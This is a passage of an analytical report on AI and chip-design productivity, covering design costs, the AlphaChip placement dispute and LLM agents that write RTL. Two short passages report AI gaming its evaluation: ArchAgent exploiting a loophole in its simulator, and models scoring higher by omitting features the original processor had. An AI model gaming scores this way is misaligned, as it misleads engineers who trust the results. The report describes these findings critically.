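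More than half of the gain came from reducing the amount of new design work. Multiplied together, the three kinds of reuse account for an 18-fold improvement, and repeating identical cores accounts for another twofold improvement. All other tools and working methods together account for about an eightfold improvement.

The model has serious weaknesses. The 2001 edition forecast gains of 37.5 percent in 2003 and 60 percent in 2005. The 2009 edition lists the same gains as having happened, but under different tool names. It then lists the tool originally forecast for 2003, an "intelligent test bench", as a 2011 improvement worth another 37.5 percent. Probably nobody went back to measure what had happened. Both editions also mention a Japanese estimate for 1999 that was 6 to 12 times higher than Gartner Dataquest's, so the level of productivity is very uncertain, and its growth may be too.

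Without the tools, companies would have designed a simpler chip, as the ITRS acknowledges, so nobody would have spent the $1.8 billion. The figure is better read as a sign that the more complex chips would not have existed.

### What a leading-edge design costs now

The most commonly quoted design costs today are about $450–500 million for a 5 nm chip and $600–650 million for a 3 nm chip. Sequoia Capital gave these ranges, without a source, when it announced its investment in Ricursive. It also put the cost of a 7 nm chip at $200–250 million and design software's share of the cost at 5 to 15 percent.

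These numbers probably go back to one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). VBsemi (2022), a chip vendor, reported a series of design costs that executives at the chip company Marvell had shown to analysts: $42.8 million at 28 nm, $249 million at 7 nm, $449 million at 5 nm, $581 million at 3 nm and $724 million at 2 nm. The last figure nearly matches the IBS estimate of $725 million in Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Sequoia's ranges fit the series at 7 nm and 5 nm and are slightly higher at 3 nm.

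The IBS estimate for 2 nm includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which leaves $257 million for everything else. So an AI system that did all the architecture, RTL and physical design for free, but no software or verification, would save at most about a third of the total.

The IBS estimate is also for an unusual project, in which a company with no reusable blocks designs a fairly large chip from scratch without AI tools. Shilov notes that start-ups usually design something smaller and license what they can, because they don't have $725 million, while large companies already have most of the blocks they need. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports that IBS recognises these differences.

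Chip companies rarely publish the budget for a single chip, so it is hard to test the estimate directly. Nvidia's 2024 R&D spending of $12.5 billion would pay for about 17 such designs, but that budget also covers software, networking and basic architecture that several products share. Shilov says that large companies spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a platform such as Nvidia's Hopper, which includes more than the design of one chip. The consultancy figures are therefore best treated as the cost of designing a chip from scratch. The next chip in an existing series could cost much less, and a new family of AI processors with all its software could cost more.

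Marvell's series puts the cost of a chip at 28 nm, a common node in 2013, at $42.8 million. That is close to the $45.4 million total cost of a portable-device chip in the 2013 ITRS roadmap's model, as reported by Kahng, Lee and Li in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*. The estimated cost rose 17-fold from 28 nm to 2 nm.

Kahng and colleagues also report that transistor density in leading processors had increased by a factor of about 1.6 at each new node since 2007. If that rate continued over the seven steps from 28 nm to 2 nm, a chip of the same size would hold about 27 times as many transistors, and the design cost per transistor would have fallen by only a little over a third. This calculation is rough because the cost estimates include software and may not describe chips of the same size. But it suggests that design productivity has grown far more slowly since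 2013 than the ITRS estimated for the 1990s and 2000s.

Mature tools seem to improve slowly. Kahng and colleagues ran three small designs through several versions of a leading placement and routing tool. The layouts from the 2010 version had 13 percent more wire and used 9 percent more power than those from the 2015 version.

### Cheaper design led to more complex chips

Between 2001 and 2009, design productivity in the ITRS model rose 13-fold. If companies had kept making the same chip, the hardware design cost would have fallen from $15 million to little more than $1 million, before allowing for higher pay. But the number of gates in the roadmap's example rose more than tenfold, which used up nearly all of the gain, and the cost stayed at about $15 million.

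When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and total spending may not fall. Economists call this a rebound. In chip design, competition made the rebound stronger. Intel had allowed other manufacturers to produce its 286, and some of them soon found ways to make it run faster than Intel's own version. Intel responded by developing better timing tools for the next processor. A company that used its tools to cut staff while its rivals used theirs to build faster chips would probably have lost its customers.

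The tools also increased the number of companies that could design chips. Gelsinger and colleagues credit synthesis-based design with making the foundry model possible and helping fabless companies multiply. Many of those companies hired their own engineers, so total design effort could rise even where the effort per gate had fallen sharply.

### Would research productivity have fallen faster without the tools?

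The best argument that progress depended on design automation is the number of designers it would otherwise have required. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates per designer per year, or about 16,000 transistors, the 320 billion transistors in AMD's MI455X would take 20 million designer-years. That is a year's work for about 40 times the entire workforce of US chip companies. The real requirement would be lower, because much of a processor consists of memory and repeated units, but still too high for anyone to have designed a comparable chip.

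Companies might then have had less reason to pay for denser manufacturing. The ITRS said the purpose of design technology was to "fill the fab", since a foundry has to sell many complex chips to recover the cost of a new process. Without customers who can use the extra transistors, there is less money for the next node. Any extra designers the industry hired would also have counted as research effort, so slower progress and greater effort would both have lowered measured productivity. Design automation provided this support cheaply. Kahng and colleagues put the revenue of design tool companies at just over 2 percent of chip sales.

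On the opposite view, transistor density comes mostly from process and equipment research, which these tools did not automate. Memory chips repeat one small cell millions of times, so they need very little design per transistor. They also drove new manufacturing processes until the early 1990s, as SIA notes, while processors followed. Memory makers could have kept paying for denser processes even if processor design had stalled. The tools may also have lowered measured research productivity by making it worthwhile for more companies to hire designers for more kinds of chip.

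The first argument seems stronger for processors, including the ones that run AI. Memory alone might have sustained Moore's law for a while, but it would not have produced a modern GPU. Some evidence also suggests that design was limiting density. After 2007, the manufacturing process allowed density to double with each node, but leading products achieved only a 1.6-fold gain, so designers were leaving part of each new node unused.

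Neither argument implies that the tools reversed the decline. If the ITRS is even roughly right, design productivity grew by about 35 percent a year for two decades. Yet research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over a period that includes those decades. This is the most relevant historical evidence against the claim that AI-automated design could reverse the decline. Research productivity can keep falling even when design is automated very rapidly, because chips become more complex and much of the research happens outside design.

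### Does it matter that AI could replace judgement?

People who expect a different result from AI can point out that earlier tools only automated tasks that engineers had already defined precisely, such as finding the smallest circuit that meets a given speed. People still decided what to build and how to organise it. Attempts in the 1980s to generate circuits from descriptions more abstract than RTL mostly failed, and in 2002 Electronic Design still described this as the obvious next stage. The 2009 roadmap projected that tools working from an executable specification would arrive in 2021 and help raise productivity to more than 31 million gates per designer-year, but engineers still write RTL in 2026.

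An AI system that could read a specification, choose an architecture and notice that the specification was wrong would do work that has not been automated in 40 years. Earlier tools led to more complex chips, so companies needed more engineers for the work the tools could not do. If AI can do that work too, companies can meet the rebound in demand for design work with more computing, which is easier to expand than a team of experienced engineers. People's share of the work could then keep shrinking, which is necessary for AI to offset the decline in research productivity for more than about a decade.

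The earlier tools also replaced judgement. Choosing gates was expert work, and designers at General Electric were so sure of this that they refused to believe the software's results. Sizing transistors and arranging them in a small space also took years to learn. These tasks look routine now because software does them. Writing RTL could well look routine soon too, and the difficult part of the job could well move again, as it moved to verification and software after logic synthesis was introduced.

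This objection is only partly convincing, because a new bottleneck is a problem for AI only if AI is bad at the new task. A system with general skills might learn verification and software along with design, which earlier tools could not do. A placement program, for example, could not learn to write tests. The history is therefore good reason to expect a rebound, but weaker evidence of how long people will remain necessary.

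Ricursive's founders themselves expect a rebound. According to Sequoia Capital, they say fast, accessible design will let everyone customise their chips and lead to a flood of new hardware. This could be very valuable for companies whose workloads run badly on general-purpose processors. But it would spread the extra design effort over many more kinds of chip, and AI processors would improve faster only to the extent that some of that effort went into them.

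## Machine learning for chip layout and circuit optimisation

Software has arranged the parts of chips since the 1980s, so a machine-learning system that does this job competes with good conventional programs as well as with engineers. Both kinds of program work on a design whose function people have already fixed, and neither can determine that the chip needs more memory. They need a set of permitted changes, such as moving a memory array, and a quick way to score the result. A conventional optimiser such as TimberWolf starts from scratch on every chip, whereas a learned optimiser uses the scores to train a neural network, which can apply what it learned on one chip to the next.

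### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's AlphaChip works on one block of a chip at a time. It decides where to put the block's macros, which are large ready-made components, mostly memory arrays. Other software places the standard cells, of which a block can have millions. As Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the system first groups the cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, typically about 30 squares by 30. It then repeats these steps many thousands of times:

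1. It takes the macros in order of size, largest first, so that the big ones don't run out of room.

2. A neural network receives the list of connections, the layout so far and the next macro. It chooses a grid square for that macro from those with enough free space, and continues until it has placed them all.

3. A simpler program places the clusters of cells. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and it pushes overlapping clusters apart.

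4. The system calculates a cost for the finished layout.

5. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to a low cost become more likely.

A proper evaluation with commercial design software takes hours, sometimes more than a day, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of examples. AlphaChip therefore uses a rough cost that a computer can work out very quickly. In the version that Google later released, with the weights its engineers recommended, this is

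*cost = wire length + 0.5 × congestion + 0.5 × density*

The software estimates the wire length of each connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points it joins and adding the rectangle's width to its height. Congestion measures how many wires need the same routes, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The 2020 version treated density as a fixed limit instead of a term in the cost function.

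The network's reward is the negative of this cost, and it arrives only after the network places the last macro. On a block with 133 macros, the network makes 133 choices and gets one score for all of them. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this delay as one reason AlphaChip learns inefficiently.

Pre-training is meant to help the network lay out a new block by first training it on others, 20 of them in Google's main experiments. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor core, a pre-trained network took 6 hours to produce layouts that a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach.

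### The dispute over AlphaChip

In June 2021 the Google group reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. On one block of a TPU, Google's own AI processor, AlphaChip's layout used 3.59 watts and the engineers' used 3.74, about 4 percent more. The areas were almost identical, and AlphaChip's layout had half the total delay from signals that arrived too late. The group also reported that AlphaChip outperformed RePlAce, a placement program from the University of California, San Diego, and simulated annealing, the method TimberWolf used. The main results covered only five TPU blocks, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because Google kept those blocks secret.

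A second team at Google argued in a paper that simulated annealing, when properly set up, did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper in 2022, after an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions.

In February 2023, a San Diego group that included creators of RePlAce reported the first independent test of Google's method (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They rebuilt the parts missing from Google's released code and ran it on public chip designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence produced better layouts than Google's method. However, the group trained the network from scratch on each design because Google had not released a pre-trained one. They later expanded the study into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

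In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024, preprint June 2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in placement algorithms, compared the two critical studies with the original. He argued that Google had used a weak version of simulated annealing and that its six-hour figure left out pre-training. He also argued that the reported timing gains on five blocks could be luck, because the function Google's method optimised ignores signal timing. Google's method had used starting positions from commercial software to group the cells, which the *Nature* paper did not disclose. In the first San Diego tests, these positions improved key measures by 7 to 10 percent.

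*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and sent it through a second review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the original authors clarified the method. They also reported a test on one more TPU block, where the layout was as good without the starting positions. Goldie and her co-authors quote a *Nature* editor as concluding that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

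Google released a pre-trained network at about the same time, but this did not persuade the critics. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported that Google did not supply benchmark results when asked. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University calculated that AlphaChip used an average of 35 percent more wire than RePlAce across 18 chips, although his figures came from the San Diego group's runs of the earlier code.

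Goldie and colleagues replied in November 2024. They mainly objected that the San Diego group had left out pre-training and so removed the method's chief advantage. They said the group had also used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested designs for old 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing technologies. Goldie and colleagues also described a blind test from May 2020, in which Google engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google cannot publish the full comparison because the tools' licences forbid it.

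Hardly anyone in this dispute is neutral. Kahng helped create a competing program. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that his critique did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper. Goldie and Mirhoseini now have Ricursive to promote. Markov also repeats accusations of fraud from a former Google engineer's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny them and cite a court declaration that the engineer had admitted having no evidence.

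### What the later tests found

The San Diego group's expanded study, which a journal accepted in December 2025, answers most of the complaints about the first one. Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained network, ran 256 collection processes, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7 nm designs. They tested three designs in three manufacturing processes and measured the results after a commercial tool had routed all the wires. The largest design in the 7 nm process gave these results:

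| Method | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total signal lateness (nanoseconds) | Time to place macros (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 26.2 | 1,387 | 820 | 0.6 |
| Cadence tool | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Human experts | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 |

AlphaChip did better on timing than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases, but annealing gave shorter wires in seven. The Cadence tool produced the shortest wires in eight. Its layouts used a median of about 3 percent less power than AlphaChip's, with a range from 8 percent less to 2 percent more.

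The study also settled two smaller points in AlphaChip's favour. With the newer code, layouts made without the commercial starting positions were about as good as those made with them. Pre-training also helped on large designs, where training from scratch sometimes failed completely, but it didn't save much time on smaller ones.

AlphaChip's heavy use of computing adds little to the cost of designing a chip. On one design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each GPU as ten processors, while simulated annealing used about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than three. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100. Even for dozens of blocks, the total would be a tiny share of a design budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. The running time is more of a problem, although they estimated that their machines trained about 2.6 times more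 slowly than Google's recommended set-up.

A more basic weakness is the cost function that the network learns to minimise. Across 30 layouts of one design, the ranking by cost agreed only loosely with the ranking by final power (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and hardly at all with timing (0.05 to 0.09). Goldie and colleagues reply, fairly, that weak correlations are common in machine learning. The test also left out poor layouts, which probably made the correlation look weaker. Still, once layouts are fairly good, lowering the cost further does not reliably produce a better chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* instead learns the reward from experts' layouts, since good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery that a simple formula misses.

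Google has almost certainly used AlphaChip in production. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, as well as 7 in Google's Axion processor. Markov suggests that Google may have used them on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues answer that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project whose engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Their answer seems more plausible for 25 blocks than for one or two, but a layout can be good enough for production without being better than another tool's.

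It is still unclear whether AlphaChip outperforms good conventional tools. Fairly strong evidence now indicates that it has no advantage on public designs, but Google's results, the only evidence on TPU blocks, indicate that it does better there. Both findings could be true, because the released network was trained on TPU blocks and the public designs are other kinds of processor. A less likely explanation is that commercial tools caught up after Google's blind test, since the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of the Cadence tool gave similar results on the one design where the San Diego group compared them.

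### Cells, circuits and caches

Nvidia has automated a smaller layout job, the drawing of standard cells. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, in Communications of the ACM, that this used to take 8 to 10 people weeks or months. Nvidia's NVCell program now does it in one night on a single GPU, using a learned component to fix violations of the manufacturing rules. These are Nvidia's own figures. If the old method took three months, the program saves 2 to 2.5 person-years each time. That is very little for a company of Nvidia's size, but engineers no longer have to wait for the cells and can redo them whenever the foundry changes its rules.

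Another Nvidia system, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. Nvidia reported in 2022 that its adders were up to 25 percent smaller than those from a leading commercial tool at the same speed. According to Dally, the company's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An adder has only a few thousand transistors. At 5,000 each, 13,000 adders would contain 65 million, less than 0.1 percent of Hopper's 80 billion. Making them a quarter smaller would save almost no area, though faster adders could help where they limit the speed of a whole block. OpenAI's Jalapeño processor also contains AI-optimised circuits.

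AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, changes the RTL code itself. A language model proposes edits to a program, other software tests and scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly and adopted the change. But DeepMind noted that the synthesis software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip may have gained little or nothing.

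ArchAgent, from researchers at Berkeley, applies AlphaEvolve to a problem closer to architecture: choosing which data a processor should discard when a cache is full. Better choices mean fewer slow accesses to main memory. On recorded memory traffic from Google's workloads, ArchAgent's policy let a simulated processor complete 5.3 percent more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier policy. On an older benchmark that researchers had studied for years, the gain was 0.9 percent. The system also found and exploited a loophole in the simulator, which is a risk whenever an imperfect score is optimised heavily.

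Commercial tools use machine learning to choose settings for existing software. A layout program has a very large number of settings, which engineers traditionally tune by trial and error. Synopsys DSO.ai automates this by running the program many times and learning which settings work. In 2023 Synopsys said that customers had used it for 100 tape-outs, with up to 25 percent lower power and more than three times the productivity. These are a vendor's best cases, and the typical gain is presumably smaller. The gain also depends on how carefully engineers had tuned the settings beforehand.

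All of these systems work on tasks where software can score an attempt with little computation. Shawn Blanton of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM that digital circuits suit machine learning better than analogue ones because they are easier to simulate and engineers describe them in structured languages.

### What a few percent is worth

At the rates Epoch AI measured, the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 5 percent in six to eight weeks, 10 percent in about three months, and 25 percent in seven or eight months. A 5 percent gain is well worth having for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but it doesn't change the pace of progress much.

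The gain for a whole chip is usually smaller than the gain on the part that AI improved. If a better layout cuts power use by 4 percent in blocks that consume half the chip's power, the chip's total falls by 2 percent. Shortening the wires also reduces power by a much smaller percentage than it reduces wire length. In one of the San Diego tests, the Cadence layout had 34 percent less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5 percent less power.

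Such gains add up across generations only if the optimiser itself keeps improving. If an AI tool makes every chip 5 percent better than it would otherwise have been, the first chip designed with it gains an extra 5 percent over its predecessor. The second chip improves on the first only as much as it would have without the tool, because both chips have the same 5 percent advantage. To raise the growth rate permanently, the tool's advantage would have to increase with every generation, from 5 percent to about 10 and then 16.

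Google reports that AlphaChip's advantage over its engineers is growing. AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2 percent less wire than the engineers' layouts in the TPU v5e, 4.5 percent less in the v5p and 6.2 percent less in Trillium. However, Google's figures compare AlphaChip with people rather than with the best available software, and the advantage grew by only 1 or 2 percentage points from one chip to the next. The amount of wire also can't shrink indefinitely, because the components take up space and the wires have to connect them, so there is less left to gain as layouts approach the best possible arrangement.

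Improvements to the design itself last longer, because engineers can keep a better cache policy in the next processor and build on it. But further improvements also become harder to find, as ArchAgent's smaller gain on the well-studied benchmark suggests.

Time savings could matter more than better layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that experts needed several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip. If software reduces this to a day, architects can see the physical consequences of a decision while they can still change it. This would help a company such as Google, which introduced four new TPU systems in a single year (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). But conventional tools can provide much of the same benefit, since the Cadence program placed even the largest San Diego designs in about two hours or less.

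Layout gains alone could at most briefly stop research productivity from falling. If performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, the rate of progress has to rise by 7 percent a year to keep research productivity constant. On top of the usual growth, optimisers would have to add about 3 percent to chip performance in the first year, another 6 percent in the second, another 9 percent in the third and nearly 50 percent in the tenth. A few percent from better placement might cover the first year, but later years would need much larger gains than anyone has found by rearranging an already specified design.

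## AI agents that write and complete chip designs

AlphaChip and similar optimisers start work after people have decided what a circuit should do, but agents built on large language models can start earlier. An agent is a language model with software that lets it repeatedly edit files, run other programs and read their output until it finishes the job or uses up its budget. With a written specification and a set of EDA tools, it can write the RTL and, in principle, take the design to a finished layout. Agents are therefore the main test of the first premise, that AI can do most design work to the required standard.

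### How an agent designs a circuit

Agents differ in detail, but most follow a cycle like this:

1. The agent reads the specification and writes a plan, which divides the circuit into blocks and sets out what each block does at every clock step.

2. It writes RTL for each block, along with a program to test it.

3. It simulates the blocks, then the whole design, and compares the results with those of a reference model. When they differ, it searches the recorded signals for the earliest error and edits the code.

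4. It runs synthesis, placement and routing, and reads the timing report, which lists the paths on which signals arrive too late.

5. It rewrites the RTL to shorten those paths and goes back to simulation, because any change may have introduced a bug.

Language models are well suited to writing chip designs because the feedback is automatic. A simulator gives a definite result without an engineer reviewing the design, so an agent can fail many times and still end up with a working circuit. Models that write ordinary software have the same advantage.

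The feedback has to be specific, though. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on writing RTL for circuits that run small language models. These circuits store values at each step and reuse them later, so a mistake may not affect the output until several steps later. The agents needed 13.4 hours of running time for each design that passed the final checks when a failed test reported only that the output was wrong, and 6.5 hours when it also gave the location of the first wrong stored value. This detail also raised the share of attempts that passed by 25 to 47 percentage points, for every agent on every task.

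Chip design tools are also much slower than the tools programmers use. In the same study, one full round of tests and synthesis on a mid-sized design took 162 minutes, so an agent with a 12-hour limit could complete at most four. That design was for an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, and it produced four tokens (word fragments) a second. A leading-edge block can take far longer. With so few attempts, an agent needs judgement closer to an experienced engineer's about what to try.

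Data is another obstacle, because language models learned to program from huge amounts of public code, but chip companies keep their best designs secret. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, calls data and existing design blocks the main barrier in this field. Some start-ups now build practice tasks from engineering feedback and sell them to AI developers. Chip companies can also train a model on their own files and run it on their own machines. According to IT-Online, Nvidia promotes its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra for this purpose and says it outperforms other open models on a standard set of RTL tasks.

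Agents also depend on a clear specification. A processor that uses an existing instruction set has an unusually clear one, because the manual defines exactly what every instruction must do. A new AI processor has no such manual, and its architects often decide what it should do while designing it.

### A processor from 219 words

The most detailed public account of an agent going from specification to layout comes from Verkor, a start-up. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system that turned a 219-word document into several versions of a complete processor core in 12 hours, without human help.

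The document specified a 32-bit processor using RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use for free. The processor had to have a five-stage pipeline, which starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished, and average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The target speed was 1.6 GHz. Within these limits, the agent had to get the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark. The agent also had manuals, a set of open-source layout tools and Spike, a free RISC-V simulator. Spike was especially valuable because the agent could check the processor's behaviour against a trusted reference.

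The system first wrote a design proposal, and a second copy of the agent reviewed parts of it by tracing instructions through the pipeline one clock cycle at a time. The system then built and tested each module before connecting them. In one early version, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still executed an instruction it had fetched from the old place. The agent wrote a script to search the recorded signals, found that the processor wasn't canceling the old instruction, and worked out a fix.

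Once its test programs ran correctly, the agent began making the processor faster. It wrote versions that lost either one or two cycles when a program branched, and took each through to a full layout instead of estimating which would be better. The one-cycle version turned out better. The agent also designed a fast four-stage multiplier that the document didn't require. These choices were good but not new. Krishna and colleagues note that the one-cycle version had the same speed-limiting path as the original MIPS processor, a 1980s design.

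The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5 percent below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this to the Intel Celeron SU2300, a low-power laptop processor that they date to 2011. Without its caches, the core covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 300,000 copies would fit into the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

Nobody has manufactured the processor, and doing so would require redoing the layout, because the agent used ASAP7, a research kit that imitates a 7 nm process but doesn't match any real factory's. The clock speed is therefore a software prediction. The evidence that the processor works is also limited. The paper's title calls it "Linux-capable", but the tests described in the paper run small programs such as CoreMark, not an operating system. A company would test a design far more before sending it to be manufactured.

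Krishna and colleagues don't give the cost of the run, but they say a system like theirs has to keep working through tens of billions of tokens. If this run used 10 billion tokens at an average of a dollar per million, it cost $10,000, or about as much as eight days of one designer's time in the industry's 2001 cost model. The run could have cost several times more and still been cheap for a processor core, although engineering students regularly build simpler five-stage processors as coursework.

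The agent made some mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. The shortcuts it designed to pass a result straight to the next instruction often slowed the whole processor, and it detected this only from the timing report. Once, when a version was too slow, it tried to restructure the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, in which one line runs after another, although the parts of a circuit operate at the same time. In one case it concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. The tools exposed these errors, but each error used time and tokens.

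The human input was brief but required expertise. Krishna and colleagues found that without the limit on cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. This suggests they settled on the 219 words after seeing what went wrong without some of them. They expect experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

They also predict that teams with these tools will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. The processor is weak evidence for this prediction. They say their system also fixed faults in a much more complex 13-stage processor, but they publish no figures for that work. Verkor also has an obvious interest in the prediction.

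*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a later project with a more typical division of labour. Agents extended a very simple RISC-V processor, while a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural ideas (such as running several instructions at once), approved the work and decided when to stop. Expensive models planned and reviewed the work, and a cheaper one implemented it. The cheaper model's recorded work came to 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on a real circuit board. Like human engineers, it ran the slowest checks least often.

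### Scores on harder tests

Older tests of AI chip design are now too easy to be useful. In January 2025 the start-up ChipAgents (2025) reported that its agent had solved 152 of the 156 problems in VerilogEval-v2, an Nvidia benchmark in which an AI writes short pieces of RTL from a written description. Two rival agents also scored above 94 percent.

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents released a much harder benchmark. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. William Wang, the head of ChipAgents, said the test was harder than existing ones because it covered the entire design process, 华尔街见闻's *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* reported.

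An agent can score low on a test like this without being bad at every stage. If a design had to pass through five stages and an agent got each one right 70 percent of the time, it would complete only 17 percent of designs. At 90 percent per stage, it would complete 59 percent. Scores on full-process tests could therefore rise quickly once agents become moderately more reliable. It is unclear how well this describes the Nvidia benchmark, because 16.6 percent could mean that the agent finished one task in six or that it did part of many.

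ChipAgents has a commercial interest in the test, because poor results for general-purpose models help its business. It sells design agents to chip companies and has raised about $134 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*. Wang would not say whether Nvidia was an investor or a customer.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. The closest thing to a newer score comes from GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model at chip design at the test's launch at the start of November, and also the best overall, with an overall score of 12 percent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top overall score to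 19.3 percent by 26 November. The overall scores include law and finance, where nearly every model scored zero at launch, so they show the pace of improvement better than the level of skill in chip design.

*IC-Atlas* (Ngai Wong, 2026) provides the clearest results for complete designs. In each of the benchmark's 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks, an agent has to produce a physical layout from a specification. Separate programs then check that the circuit works and obeys the physical rules, and measure its performance with the effects of the real wiring included. Six agents attempted each task twice, making 396 attempts in total. Of the final designs, 25.0 percent of the digital ones and 35.2 percent of the analogue ones met every requirement.

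The successful designs were often much better than the baseline, because the agents had improved both the architecture and the layout. The agents that failed had trouble predicting how a change at one stage would affect another. Some also lost a working version while trying to improve it, or found a fault but failed to repair it. Losing a working version seems fairly easy to prevent with software that saves every valid design, so some of the failures may disappear without better models. Understanding how the stages affect each other is closer to the work of senior engineers.

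AIChipBench covers only RTL, but its designs are larger. When agents started with little more than a list of the required connections, the accepted designs added a median of roughly 6,000 to 34,000 lines of code, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues also gave the agents correct designs and asked them to raise the speed by at least 5 percent with almost no extra area. More than a third of these attempts ended without a correct design. The overall score multiplies the success rates on the two kinds of task, so an agent that succeeded half the time on each would get 25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 25, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than 17.

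A success rate of 25 or 50 percent would not matter much if companies could reliably recognise the good designs, because they could cheaply run many attempts. At a 25 percent success rate, eight independent attempts would produce at least one success 90 percent of the time, though real attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. But many faulty designs pass the checks in AIChipBench. Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed every test, including tests the agents had never seen, and found that 45 failed on new inputs and conditions.

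They give an example of how a fault can stay hidden. Suppose a circuit saves a result before the next block is ready to receive it. If that block is busy for a few clock cycles, the circuit saves the same result again. The current output is still correct, and the error appears only when a later step reads the extra entry. Repeated attempts don't help with a fault like this, because a company that keeps the first design to pass its tests will often keep a faulty one.

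OpenAI tested its own models on two small open-source RISC-V processors and published the results in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* in November 2026. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). Across 9,881 scored runs, the models either improved the existing RTL or wrote a new processor from a written specification. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at improving the RTL of both processors, and on one of them it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

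Surprisingly, all five models did better when they wrote a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI cautions that a model can gain an advantage by leaving out features the original had, such as performance counters. It says future tests need stricter requirements, area limits and timing checks after synthesis. The code for both processors is also public, so the models may have trained on it. Both problems affect old and new models alike, so the improvement between model versions is more informative than the scores themselves.

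### What companies use and what they have announced

OpenAI's work with AMD is the best evidence that language models can improve commercial designs. OpenAI reported that its models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent, even though engineers had already heavily optimised those blocks. The models used Synopsys tools to check that each new version still did the same job. AMD included some of the changes in a recently taped-out chip and others in the design files for later products. Blocks in AMD's next flagship CPU improved by less than 10 percent. OpenAI had already used its models on its own Jalapeño processor, and estimates that they reduced the circuit area of two main computing units by 13 and 10 percent.

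AMD's decision to tape out the new circuits is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because AMD will have to pay for a respin if the circuits are faulty. But 14 percent is the best result for any single block, not the gain for the whole GPU. If the whole GPU improved by 14 percent, that would equal about four months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips.

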